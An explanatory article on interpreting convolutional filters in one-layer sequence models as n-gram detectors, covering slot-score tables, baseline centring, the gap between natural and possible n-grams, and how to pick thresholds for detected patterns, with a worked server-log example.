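# Reading convolutional filters in sequence models as n-gram detectors, and finding filters that mix several patterns

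## How a convolutional filter scores a sequence of events

A convolutional *filter* is a small set of learned weights, and a neural network applies the same weights at every position of its input. In a sequence model, the input may consist of words, actions recorded in a server's log, or DNA letters. Each item in the sequence is an *event*, and a run of *n* consecutive events is an *n-gram*. At each position, the filter produces a single number, its score for the n-gram it covers.

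A filter scores some n-grams higher than others, so people commonly read it as a detector for those n-grams. For example, one filter might detect "not good", and another a login followed by a logout. This reading is attractive because it turns a matrix of numbers into a phrase. For a network with one convolutional layer, fairly simple arithmetic can largely settle whether the reading is true of a particular filter.

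### One-hot codes and embeddings

A network computes with numbers, so each event needs a vector. The simplest choice is a *one-hot code*, which has one entry for each kind of event, with a 1 in the entry for the event being coded and 0 in all the others. If a server log has four kinds of event, in the order open a file (O), write (W), login (L) and logout (X), then O becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and L becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). One-hot codes suit DNA well because it has only four letters. For example, *Integrating protein and DNA embeddings for improving genome-wide transcription factor binding site prediction* (Basnet and Cheng, 2026) codes a stretch of 1,000 letters as a 1,000-by-4 matrix.

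One-hot codes make all events equally dissimilar. Goldberg points out in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) that "dog" is then no closer to "cat" than to "thinking", and what a network learns about "dog" doesn't help it with "cat". For large vocabularies, most people therefore use *embeddings*, which are shorter vectors of learned numbers that are similar for similar events. The embeddings of $|V|$ distinct events, each with $d$ entries, form the rows of a $|V| \times d$ matrix $\mathbf{E}$. Multiplying an event's one-hot code by $\mathbf{E}$ selects that event's row.

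Which words count as similar depends on how their vectors were trained. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, started from 300-entry word vectors that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of news. In those vectors the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words appear in the same places in sentences. This is unhelpful for telling good reviews from bad ones. After Kim let training on movie reviews adjust the vectors, the nearest neighbours of "bad" became "terrible", "horrible" and "lousy".

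Software logs need one more step, because raw log lines contain details that change every time. *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Log-based Failure Prediction* (Hadadi, Dawes and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, which is to mask the changing parts, so that "Received block 2" becomes "Received block *", and treat each distinct masked line as one event with its own ID number. The log is then a sequence over a fixed vocabulary, like a text.

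### The score of one n-gram

A filter of width $\ell$ has $\ell$ *slots*, one for each event in the window, and each slot $k$ holds a weight vector $\mathbf{f}^{(k)}$ as long as an event's vector. To score an n-gram, multiply every entry of its event vectors by the weight in the same place and add everything up. This is an inner product, and the sum falls apart neatly by slot:

$$\langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{f} \rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \langle \mathbf{x}_k, \mathbf{f}^{(k)} \rangle$$

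Here $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the vector of the event in slot $k$, and $\mathbf{u}$ is all $\ell$ vectors laid end to end. Each term on the right is a *slot score*, the amount that the event in one slot adds to the n-gram's score. This split is exact because it only groups the terms of a sum. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) bases its analysis on it. One filter in the paper, trained on reviews of electronic products, gave "still working perfect" a score of 6.42, the sum of 1.58 from "still" in slot 1, 1.22 from "working" in slot 2 and 3.62 from "perfect" in slot 3.

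A slot score depends only on the event and the slot, so one can compute all of them in advance and store them in a *slot-score table* with a row for each event and a column for each slot. The table is the filter's weight matrix if events have one-hot codes, and the product of $\mathbf{E}$ and the filter if they have embeddings. The score of any n-gram is the sum of one entry from each column, so the table determines everything a first-layer filter does, apart from a constant discussed below. For example, Kim's movie-review data had a vocabulary of 18,765 words, so a width-3 filter has 56,295 slot scores, which determine its score for all 6.6 trillion three-word combinations.

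An event in slot 1 contributes the same amount whatever stands in slot 2, so a filter cannot give a particular pair of events a bonus beyond the sum of their separate slot scores. Embeddings also restrict the scores. A width-3 filter over 300-dimensional vectors has only 900 weights to set all 56,295 entries in the table. Events with similar vectors must get similar scores in a given slot, because the difference is at most the distance between the two vectors times the length of the slot's weight vector. If the vectors for "good" and "bad" lie close together, a filter needs large weights along the few directions in which they differ to separate them.

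For the server log, suppose that training has produced a width-2 filter with this slot-score table:

| Event | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| O (open file) | 2 | 0 |
| W (write) | 0 | 3 |
| L (login) | 3 | −2 |
| X (logout) | −2 | 2 |

Open then write scores 2 + 3 = 5, and write then open scores 0 + 0 = 0. The slots let the filter distinguish the same events in different orders, which a model that only counts words can't do. In Goldberg's example, "it was not good, it was actually quite bad", swapping "good" and "bad" reverses the judgment but leaves every word count unchanged.

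### From scores to a decision

A sequence of $n$ events has $n - \ell + 1$ windows of width $\ell$, and the filter scores each of them with the same weights. (Many networks first pad the sequence with blank events at both ends. Without padding, the first and last events fall under fewer slots than the events in the middle.) A network has many filters, so write $F_{ij}$ for the score of filter $j$ at position $i$. The whole one-layer network is then

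$$F_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle + b_j$$

$$p_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\max_i F_{ij}\right)$$

$$\mathbf{o} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c})$$

The number $b_j$ is the filter's *bias*, a constant added to every score. Jacovi and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it is the same for all n-grams and so cannot change which of them the filter ranks highest. It does matter for the next operation, ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, because the bias affects which scores are negative.

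*Max-pooling*, the $\max_i$ in the second line, keeps only the highest of the scores that a filter gives along the sequence. Some networks apply ReLU before pooling and some after, with the same result, because a larger input to ReLU never gives a smaller output. Pooling lets the network handle sequences of any length, but it discards how many times a pattern occurred and the order in which different patterns occurred, as Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014) pointed out in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*. Their own network kept several of the highest scores for that reason. Plain max-pooling makes the network easier to interpret, though, because each pooled score comes from one n-gram (barring ties), which one can look up.

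The last line is the readout. The *readout weight* $W_{cj}$, an entry of the matrix $\mathbf{W}$, sets how strongly filter $j$'s pooled score counts for or against class $c$, and $\mathbf{c}$ holds one constant per class. Softmax turns the class scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The class scores are linear in the pooled scores, so filter $j$ contributes exactly $W_{cj}\,p_j$ to the score of class $c$. If further non-linear layers follow the pooling, a filter's contribution is no longer a simple product and is much harder to work out.

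Training repeatedly adjusts the filters, biases and readout weights together, and usually the embeddings too, to reduce the error on labelled examples. No one chooses a filter's pattern in advance, so each filter ends up responding to whatever happened to lower the error, given the rest of the network.

The server-log filter shows the steps on a small scale. Let its bias be zero, and let a session consist of login, open, write, write, logout:

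| Position | n-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L O | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | O W | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | W W | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | W X | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Max-pooling keeps the score of 5 for "open then write", and ReLU leaves it unchanged. Suppose the network has only this filter and sorts sessions into "review" and "ignore". The readout weight is 2 and the constant is −9 for "review", and both are zero for "ignore". The class scores are then 2 × 5 − 9 = 1 for "review" and 0 for "ignore", and softmax gives "review" a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%.

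In a session where a user logs in, opens a file and logs out, login then open scores 3 and open then logout scores 4. The pooled score is therefore 4, the class score for "review" is −1, and its probability drops to 27%. Max-pooling always selects an n-gram, even if nothing in the sequence matches the filter well. The classification changes at a pooled score of 4.5, which is therefore this filter's *threshold*, the score above which its response matters for the output. (A bias of −4.5 would build the threshold into the filter, so ReLU would output 0.5 for open then write and zero for open then logout.) The threshold is easy to find here because the network has only one filter. When hundreds of filters contribute to the output, no single score determines the classification, so the analyst has to choose a threshold.

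A third session consists of a login and an immediate logout. Its only window scores 3 + 2 = 5, so "review" again gets 73%. The pairs "open, write" and "login, logout" have no event in common, but both pass the threshold with a score of 5. The readout receives only that score, so it can't distinguish them.

### Where the n-gram-detector reading comes from

Jacovi and colleagues set down the usual account of such networks in three steps, and credit it to Goldberg's primer:

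1. Each filter is an n-gram detector that specialises in one family of closely related n-grams.
2. Max-pooling extracts the n-grams that are relevant to the decision.
3. The rest of the network classifies the text on the basis of what pooling kept.

Convolutional filters were applied to sequences before they were described as n-gram detectors. Around 1990, time-delay networks slid learned weights along speech recordings to recognise phonemes, and in 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston combined the idea with max-pooling for sentences. Kalchbrenner and colleagues stated the interpretation explicitly in 2014, writing that training turns each filter into a detector for one "specific class of n-grams". After training a network on the sentiment of movie reviews, they ranked every seven-word sequence in their validation and test sentences by how strongly it activated each of the 288 detectors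 in the first layer, and printed the top five for four of them. One list contained praise, another contained complaints, and the other two contained phrases built around "not" and around "too", respectively. The lists are persuasive, but they cover only four of the 288 detectors and only the top five sequences for each, so they don't show what else those detectors responded to slightly less strongly.

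Later in the same year, Kim reduced the design to the single layer described above, with 100 filters each of widths 3, 4 and 5, and improved on the best published results in four of seven benchmark tasks. On the five-class version of the movie-review task, Kim's network reached 45.0% accuracy with randomly initialised word vectors, compared with 37.4% for the essentially identical architecture that Kalchbrenner and colleagues had used as a baseline. Kim attributed the gap to the larger number of filters and widths. These results help explain why such a simple network was worth interpreting. Kim described pooling as a way to capture the most important feature, meaning the one with the highest value, but measured only accuracy and examined the word vectors, without inspecting the filters.

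Goldberg's 2016 journal tutorial gave this reading its textbook form. Goldberg writes that a filter "learns to identify informative k-grams" (n-grams) as it slides over the sequence, and that each pooled score "ideally" specialises in one sort of predictor. The word "ideally" marks this specialisation as a hope about what training will produce. By 2018, Jacovi and colleagues described the account as common wisdom and set out to test it.

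It follows from the formulas that pooling passes on one score per filter and that the classification depends on those scores, but not that a filter's high-scoring n-grams form a single family. The formulas allow any table of slot scores that the embeddings can produce, including the server-log filter's, which puts two unrelated n-grams above the threshold. We can find out how often trained networks contain *mixed filters* of this kind only by examining trained networks.

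The answer matters in practice because people act on filter readings. They explain single predictions by tracing each pooled score back to its n-gram and showing the user the phrases behind the prediction. They also use filter readings to find patterns in logs. Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Predictive Sequential Pattern Mining via Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained 25 width-3 filters on records of students' actions in online courses, and suggested that instructors could review the resulting patterns by hand and intervene in later courses. Hadadi and colleagues found that a convolutional network with learned event embeddings was the best overall of the designs they compared for predicting software failures from logs, so engineers have reason to ask what such a network responds to. Reading filters this way is routine in genetics. Li (2026), in *DeepGeSeq*, a software library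 for modelling DNA, describes the first-layer filters as "motif detectors". A motif is a short DNA pattern, such as one that a particular regulatory protein binds to. Basnet and Cheng, whose network has 320 first-layer filters, report that it recovered 160 known motifs as evidence that their model is biologically interpretable. In each case somebody names a filter and then relies on the name. An administrator who had labelled the server-log filter "open then write", for example, would wrongly attribute the alert on the login-and-logout session to a write that never took place.

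## Reading a filter's weights directly

Since the slot-score table determines how a first-layer filter ranks all n-grams, the obvious way to find out what the filter detects is to compute the table and look at it. Multiplying the embedding matrix by the weight vector of slot 1 gives a column with one score for every event in the vocabulary. Do the same for the other slots and put the columns side by side:

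$$\mathbf{T} = \mathbf{E}\,\left[\,\mathbf{f}^{(1)} \;\; \mathbf{f}^{(2)} \; \cdots \; \mathbf{f}^{(\ell)}\,\right]$$

The next step is to sort each column and list the highest-scoring events. Colin Morris read the filters of a Google language model this way and gives a small example of the scoring. If the character "x" has the embedding (1, −1) and a slot has the weights (1, 0.5), then "x" scores 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 in that slot. The procedure is appealing largely because it needs one matrix multiplication and no data.

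For the server-log filter, the top event is login in slot 1 and write in slot 2, each with a score of 3. Taking the top event from each slot gives "login, write", but the pairs that set off an alert in the example sessions were "open, write" and "login, logout". So this method can fail even on a table of eight numbers, and it fails in more ways on larger tables.

### Many tables for the same filter

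An n-gram's score takes exactly one entry from each column. If you add 2 to every entry in slot 1 and subtract 2 from every entry in slot 2, all n-gram scores stay as they were. Each cell below gives the scores for slot 1 and slot 2, in that order:

| Event | Original | Shifted by 2 | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| O (open file) | 2, 0 | 4, −2 | 1.25, −0.75 |
| W (write) | 0, 3 | 2, 1 | −0.75, 2.25 |
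| L (login) | 3, −2 | 5, −4 | 2.25, −2.75 |
| X (logout) | −2, 2 | 0, 0 | −2.75, 1.25 |
| Constant added to every n-gram | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The shifted version still gives open then write a score of 4 + 1 = 5 and login then logout a score of 5 + 0 = 5, even though logout seems to have no effect in either slot.

Physicists call this a *gauge freedom*, and biologists who fit such tables to DNA and proteins have borrowed the term. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the one-hot entries at each position always summing to one. A table with $\ell$ slots and a constant has $\ell$ independent shifts, one for each slot, because adding a number to every entry in a slot can be offset by subtracting it from the constant. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) points out that more data can't resolve the ambiguity, because it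 comes from the form of the model and all the equivalent tables make identical predictions.

Embeddings don't remove the ambiguity either. A filter with a few hundred weights usually can't produce the shifted table from the same embeddings. But adding one fixed vector to every embedding shifts each column by a constant, and adjusting the filter's bias then restores every score. A column's zero point therefore depends on an offset shared by all the embeddings, which doesn't affect what the network computes.

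Changing a slot's baseline doesn't change the difference between two words' scores in that slot. In the review filter that Jacovi and colleagues analyzed, "perfect" scores 3.62 − 2.65 = 0.97 higher than "great" in slot 3. The baselines do affect how a phrase's total score is divided among the slots. "Still working perfect" scores 6.42, and "perfect" looks like the main reason because it contributes 3.62, against 1.58 for "still". But if we subtract 2 from every score in slot 3 and add 2 to every score in slot 1, "still" contributes 3.58 and "perfect" only 1.62, while the total and the network's output stay the same.

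The remedy is to centre each slot on a stated baseline before interpreting anything, as Zamuner and De Los Rios (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks based classifiers for categorical inputs*, also recommend for neural networks more generally. Subtract a weighted average from each column and add what was subtracted to the constant:

$$T_{v,k} \;\rightarrow\; T_{v,k} - \sum_{u} \pi_k(u)\, T_{u,k}$$

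Here $\pi_k(u)$ is the weight of event $u$ in the baseline for slot $k$, and the weights for each slot sum to one. *Beyond position weight matrices* (2013), a paper on how proteins bind to DNA, uses this formula with equal weights for the four DNA letters. Centring with equal weights gives the column with the smallest sum of squares among all equivalent columns. In the server-log filter, both columns have a mean of 0.75, so the constant becomes 1.5, which is the average score of all 16 possible pairs. The original and shifted tables give the same centred table, which shows that the centring worked.

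Posfai and colleagues also describe tables that measure each letter against a chosen reference sequence, or against the best letter at its position, instead of an equal-weight average. Thousands of rare words make up most of any vocabulary and dominate an equal-weight average, so it makes more sense to weight each word or event by how often it occurs. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that three quarters of the events in slot 2 are writes and the other three kinds are equally common. The average for the slot is then 2.25, and logout, which scored 1.25 above the equal-weight baseline, falls 0.25 below the new one. A claim that a slot "penalises" an event therefore needs to state the baseline.

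Training with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, sometimes sets the baseline because it favours the smallest of several equivalent tables. But Posfai and colleagues warn that such a penalty also changes the model's predictions, whereas centring the table after training does not.

All of this holds only if every slot contains exactly one event. Zero padding violates this condition because a blank position is a vector of zeros, which adds nothing to the score with either table. For example, if the last window of a padded session holds a logout and a blank, it scores −2 with the original table and 0 with the shifted one, so the two tables no longer describe the same filter. Giving the blank its own row of zeros in the original table, and shifting that row along with the others, fixes this.

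The equivalence breaks more thoroughly when a step can hold several events. If each step covers a minute of the log, one slot may hold a login and an open, and a shift of 2 then adds 4, while an empty minute adds nothing. In such data a score of zero is the contribution of an empty slot, so it is better to leave the table uncentred.

### Weights that training had no reason to control

Training adjusts a weight only if the weight affects the error on the training data. In the example sessions, login always comes first and logout always comes last, so without padding, login never appears in slot 2 and logout never appears in slot 1. These are the only two entries with a score of −2. Changing them would not change any classification, so they are not evidence that the filter suppresses misplaced logins and logouts. They also enter the equal-weight average, which is another reason to build a baseline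 only from events that occur in the slot.

With one-hot codes, the filter's entry for an event that never occurs in a slot keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. With embeddings, that entry changes whenever training adjusts the filter for events with similar vectors.

Morris ran into this in lm_1b, a language model that Google had just released. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues trained such models on about 0.8 billion words in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016). The network reads each word as a string of characters, with a marker at each end and padding to a fixed length. It slides 4,096 convolutional filters along the string and max-pools each filter's output over the word. The vocabulary of 256 characters is far smaller than a vocabulary of words, so the tables should be easier to read.

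Morris computed them and found them "surprisingly (and disappointingly) hard to interpret". He published up to 128 filters of each width, roughly 600 in all. One filter of width 4 responds to "overwhelming", "when", "whole" and "world". The top characters in its four slots are w, F, Q and l. The w and l make sense, since "whel", "whol" and "worl" all begin and end that way. But a capital F or Q rarely follows a lower-case w, so a high weight there barely hurts the model's performance.

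The published tables contain many similar cases. One width-5 filter gives its highest scores to ages such as "26-year-old", along with "AIDS", "welcome" and "rely". In three of these four, the scored stretch begins with the start-of-word marker. Morris ranks that marker only eighth for slot 1, behind Q, C, A, Z, the slash, U and V, so an analyst who read only the top five characters would miss the one that most of the best matches share. In several other filters, the top character in slot 1 is a start-of-sentence marker, which no ordinary word contains. These results remain even after Morris removed characters from positions where they logically cannot appear.

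Morris had earlier found many readable detectors in a different kind of network, a restricted Boltzmann machine trained on the names of software repositories. That network learned which strings of characters are likely, so a high weight on an implausible character raised its error. The language model only has to predict the next word, and nothing in that task lowers the weights on strings it never receives. This explanation seems right but is incomplete. Morris also looked at the top-scoring words themselves, ignoring the weights, and found that for most filters the words had little in common. Weights on strings the model never receives can't explain that, because the top-scoring words are real inputs.

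### The best possible n-gram and the best natural one

A table can also mislead when every event does occur in every slot, because the top events may never occur together. Jacovi and colleagues measured how much this matters. For each filter, they compared the highest-scoring natural n-gram, found by scoring every n-gram in a corpus, with the highest-scoring *possible* n-gram, meaning any combination of words from the vocabulary. The second search is trivial for a first-layer filter: take the top word from each column and add up the scores. In their model of electronics reviews, known as Elec, the best natural n-grams scored 30% less than the best possible ones on average, a gap of 2.5 points. Six of the nine filters whose results they printed show what this looks like:

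| Best natural n-gram | Score | Top word in each slot | Sum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poorly designed junk | 7.31 | poorly, displaying, landfill | 10.28 | 29% |
| a minor drawback | 6.11 | workstation, high-quality, drawback | 9.27 | 34% |
| still working perfect | 6.42 | saves, delight, invaluable | 9.0 | 29% |
| absolutely gorgeous (full stop) | 5.36 | complain, gorgeous, expect | 7.63 | 30% |
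| one little hitch | 5.72 | path, delight, everyday | 9.54 | 40% |
| a mediocre product | 6.91 | began, mediocre, product | 8.42 | 18% |

Some of these top words would mislead an analyst about the filter's sentiment. The filter that responds most to "one little hitch" has "delight" at the top of slot 2, and the one that responds most to "absolutely gorgeous" has "complain" at the top of slot 1. The best natural n-grams almost never reach the maximum in every slot. "A mediocre product" comes closest in the table, with the top word in two of three slots and the smallest shortfall.

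For the "still working perfect" filter, the paper lists the seven best natural n-grams and the seven top words in each slot. Of those 21 words, only "works", "holding", "perfect" and "invaluable" appear in the same slot in any of the seven n-grams. The rest include "crt" and "dhcp", and in slot 3 both "cm" (3.61) and "england" (3.09) score above "great" (2.65). Jacovi and colleagues explain that a word like "crt" can score highly in slot 1 without doing harm if it rarely or never appears there alongside other high-scoring words. Max-pooling then seldom selects an n-gram containing it, so its score is "essentially random". Unlike the misplaced "login", which never occurs in its slot, "crt" may well occur in slot 1, but without other high-scoring words beside it.

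The high scores are real all the same. "Crt working perfect" would score 2.1 + 1.22 + 3.62 = 6.94, more than any n-gram in the corpus, and the filter would respond if a reviewer wrote it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that someone could exploit this to mislead a classifier by inserting a few odd-looking n-grams, though they left the idea untested. The table is an accurate account of how the filter would react to any input. It goes wrong as an account of what the filter picks out in the texts it was trained for. (Part of the reason for the gap is that one filter can serve several families of n-grams that rely on different slots.)

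*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives a reason to look beyond the data. The paper studies a recurrent network trained on image captions. No slot-score table exists for this network, so the researchers searched for strong inputs by gradually adjusting a soft mixture of words until it settled on one word per position. The resulting five-word strings activated the units more than the best strings in the corpus did. For a unit that predicts the word "race", the corpus gave "finish line at a horse" (9.45), while the search produced a jumble of words about horses and motorcycles (13.32). The corpus example alone would not have shown that the unit also responds to words about motorcycles. For the half of the network that predicts visual features, the search rarely put function words such as "a" and "the" into the best inputs, which suggests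 that corpus examples contain many of them only because captions do.

The same gap appears in a larger language model. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) constructed prompts for Pythia-12B that consistently produced higher activations than the best examples in a dataset. One neuron responds to "i.e." and to "for example", and even more strongly to the two run together, which people seldom write. But stronger prompts were less fluent. When they searched for prompts that make "dog" the most likely next word, the most natural-looking prompt failed and the strongest was gibberish. *ADAPT* (2026), a more recent method of this kind, gives another reason to construct inputs. If two features always occur together in a corpus, such as a topic and the language of the text, corpus examples cannot show which of them a unit responds to.

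An analyst who wants to explain a classifier's decisions on ordinary reviews should start from the natural n-grams. The possible n-grams also matter if inputs may be hostile or unfamiliar, and a large gap between the two scores is itself a warning sign.

### When the weights are enough

A small vocabulary makes most of these difficulties manageable, because one can list the n-grams themselves instead of the top events. The server-log filter has only 16 pairs:

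| First event | then O | then W | then L | then X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O (open file) | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| W (write) | 0 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| L (login) | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| X (logout) | −2 | 1 | −4 | 0 |

Three pairs pass the threshold of 4.5. If the server accepts writes only to an open file, login followed by write never occurs, and the other two pairs are the ones that set off the alerts. The list of pairs that pass is the same for every equivalent version of the slot-score table, so it needs no baseline. Much the same method works for DNA, which has 65,536 possible eight-letter sequences. A bacterial genome of a few million letters is long enough to contain each of them dozens of times, so training data can constrain most of the scores. But with a large vocabulary of words, the data contain only a tiny fraction of the possible n-grams.

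Sparse weights help as well. If one entry stands far above the rest of its column and the other columns are nearly flat, there is little left to misread. The spread within a column is the quantity to check, since shifting a column doesn't alter it. Morris's readable filters are mostly of this kind. Many of the width-1 filters respond to only one or two characters, including one that detects "k". At width 2, Morris's tables include a filter whose top characters are a hyphen and a 7, and its best word is the sports score "6-7". A width-5 filter has by far its largest weight on a hyphen in the last slot, and its best words are "Blu-ray", "Secretary-General" and "19th-century". Even so, "Budget" comes eighth on that filter's list, ahead of "pre-tax", so the remaining weights do count for something. (Some training methods push filters towards sparse weights on purpose.)

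Shortened lists of weights can hide what a filter detects. One width-1 filter looked dead in Morris's tables, which left out most characters beyond the basic English set, but it had a weight of 0.1 on one of the omitted bytes and responded only to that byte. Sorting the full column before shortening it is safer.

Beyond the first layer, a table with one score per event and position is no longer a complete description, because the network can respond to combinations. Zamuner and De Los Rios measured a comparable loss in a shallow network they trained on simplified images of handwritten digits. They rewrote the network's output as a sum of terms for single pixels, pairs of pixels and larger groups. The full network classified 91.4% of test images correctly. With only the constant and the single-pixel terms, which correspond to a slot-score table, accuracy fell to 72.5%. Adding the pairs raised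 it to 90.8%.

People still read weights in current language models, but they check the result against activations. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a single neuron's weight vector into several "channels", each with its own list of top vocabulary items and a short description. For one neuron in Google's Gemma 2, the channels include time expressions, negation and terms from interface programming. A language model then writes sentences that should activate the neuron if a description is right, and others that should not, and a statistical test compares the neuron's responses to the two sets. The equivalent check is easier for a one-layer filter, because the analyst can score every n-gram in the corpus and see which ones score highest.

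## Choosing which n-grams count as detected

After ranking a corpus's n-grams by a filter's score, the analyst has to decide how far down the list the filter still counts as detecting something. Some analysts rank every window, while others rank only the highest-scoring window from each sequence, which suits a max-pooling network. They then keep a fixed number of the top n-grams, those that reach some share of the filter's highest score, or those above a threshold derived from the network's output.

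### Fixed lists

Work on text has mostly used lists of fixed length, such as the top-five lists that Kalchbrenner and colleagues printed. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Medical Diagnosis from Admission Notes* (2017) gives the ten highest-scoring phrases per filter and concludes that each filter "tends to detect a specific pattern", such as phrases containing "aortic stenosis" or descriptions of chest pain. Ten phrases can't support that conclusion, because the list is the same length whether the filter responds strongly to ten n-grams or ten thousand. A short list can also end while the scores are still high. In the filter that Jacovi and colleagues examined most closely, the seventh-best n-gram, "still holding strong", scores 5.37, which is 84% of the top score of 6.42.

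Short lists also make it easy to find a single explanation that fits every n-gram. In *Predicting Discharge Medications at Admission Time Based on Deep Learning* (2017), the top five n-grams for one filter include two phrases about dialysis and "black stools prior". The paper explains that black stools are a common symptom of end-stage kidney disease, which dialysis treats. That may be right, but doctors usually take black stools as a sign of bleeding in the gut, and the filter may respond to two different patterns.

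Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, trained a network on complaints to a US consumer finance agency to predict whether the company would respond in time. They labelled one filter "reference to phone calls/voicemails". Of its five top phrases, one mentions receiving a call and another getting a "voice", presumably a voicemail. Two concern derogatory entries, apparently on credit records, and the last is about "a company called" something, where "called" only means "named". (Their filters read the output of a language model, which adjusts each word's vector to its context, so the phrases show only part of what a filter received.)

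### A share of the maximum

Geneticists usually set the threshold relative to the filter's highest activation. Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016), in *Basset*, counted the letters in DNA sequences that activated a filter to more than half its maximum. Angermueller, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCpG*, used the same threshold for a network that predicts methylation, a chemical mark on DNA. They computed each filter's activation at every position in a set of sequences and kept every window whose activation exceeded half the highest in the set.

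The half-maximum rule is still in use, for example in *PlantDeepMeth* (2025), but others use different thresholds. Li describes the method in DeepGeSeq as similar to Basset's but requires 90% of the maximum. Thompson, Martín and colleagues (2025), in *Massive experimental quantification allows interpretable deep learning of protein aggregation*, keep the ten best n-grams or those with at least 75% of the maximum, whichever set is smaller. They are strict because they trained on random protein sequences. With 20 amino acids, any particular run of three has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of appearing at a given position, so few n-grams recur often enough for a filter to learn them exactly.

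The choice of percentage makes a large difference even for the server-log filter. The three example sessions contain six different pairs. "Open, write" and "login, logout" score 5, "open, logout" scores 4, "login, open" and "write, write" score 3, and "write, logout" scores 2.

| Share of the highest score | Cut-off | Pairs that count as detected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | open–write, login–logout |
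| 75% | 3.75 | open–write, login–logout, open–logout |
| 50% | 2.5 | all except write–logout |

The 90% cut happens to match this filter's true threshold of 4.5. The half-maximum rule counts three pairs as detected even though they never cause an alert.

A threshold set as a share of the maximum also depends on where zero lies, so it can select different n-grams in two networks that make identical decisions. Suppose we lower the filter's bias by 2 and raise the constant for "review" from −9 to −5. The network classifies every session as before, but the highest score is now 3 and half of it is 1.5. "Login, open" and "write, write" now score 1 and no longer count. The network that Thompson, Martín and colleagues built avoids this problem because it raises *e* to the power of each score. An activation of at least 75% of the maximum then means a raw score within ln(4/3), or about 0.29, of the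 highest, whatever the bias.

The choice of maximum also matters. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, kept the best window from each DNA sequence if it reached 70% of the highest score *possible* for that filter. This would work badly for words because, for many filters, even the best natural n-gram in the Elec product reviews scores below that cutoff. For the "still working perfect" filter, the cutoff would be 6.3 and only the top n-gram would pass.

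Li tested the 90% rule on artificial data by planting the binding patterns of four proteins in random stretches of DNA and training a network with 20 first-layer filters. Three filters each matched a different planted pattern, and two more both matched the fourth. This shows that the procedure can recover a pattern that a filter has learned. But a network with five filters for every pattern is unlikely to put two patterns in one filter, and a 90% cutoff would miss a second pattern that peaked at 80%.

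### Deliberate and accidental n-grams

Since max-pooling always selects something, a pooled n-gram need not match its filter well. Jacovi and colleagues call an n-gram *deliberate* if pooling selects it because the filter scores it highly, and *accidental* if it wins only because everything else in the text scored even lower. They illustrate this with a small model of ten filters. One review praises a product's fit, looks and protection, and the model correctly calls it positive. These are the n-grams that pooling kept, with the slot scores added up:

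| Class the filter supports | n-gram | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | (full stop) very well | 5.78 |
| Positive | perfectly (full stop) very | 4.57 |
| Positive | (unknown word) fits perfectly | 4.12 |
| Positive | (padding) (padding) my | 2.51 |
| Negative | good protection (padding) | 2.11 |
| Negative | fits perfectly (full stop) | 2.10 |
| Negative | (padding) my (unknown word) | 1.45 |
| Negative | (full stop) very well | 1.41 |
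| Negative | looking and offers | 1.22 |
| Negative | (unknown word) fits perfectly | 0.92 |

If an explanation listed all the pooled n-grams, "good protection" would appear as evidence that the review is negative. Two n-grams each appear twice in the table, with a high score for a positive filter and a low score for a negative one. So whether an n-gram is deliberate or accidental depends on the filter.

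No single threshold works for all ten filters. In a negative review given to the same model, "sucked was not" scores 2.89 and passes its filter's threshold, while "work overall a" scores 3.59 and fails a different filter's threshold.

Accidental n-grams also affect summaries of filters. *QTFPred* (2025) predicts where proteins bind to DNA. It takes the 100-letter region with the strongest predicted binding from each test sequence and collects each filter's highest-scoring 16-letter window there. The paper gives no minimum score, and without one, every sequence contributes a window to every filter, even when the sequence lacks that filter's pattern.

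### A threshold tied to the output

To separate the two kinds of n-gram, Jacovi and colleagues look for the score above which a filter's response goes with the network's decision. They proceed as follows for each filter $j$:

1. Assign the filter to the class for which it has the largest readout weight, $c_j = \arg\max_k W_{kj}$.
2. Run the network over a set of texts. For each text $i$, record the filter's pooled score $p_j^i$ and whether the predicted class $c^i$ is the filter's class.
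3. For each possible threshold $t$, take the texts in which the pooled score is at least $t$ and compute the *purity*, the fraction of them in which the prediction agrees with the filter:

$$\text{purity}_j(t) = \frac{\left|\{\,i : p_j^i \ge t \text{ and } c^i = c_j\,\}\right|}{\left|\{\,i : p_j^i \ge t\,\}\right|}$$

4. Choose the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75, a value that worked well in their experiments.

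The comparison is with the network's prediction, right or wrong, since the aim is to explain the network.

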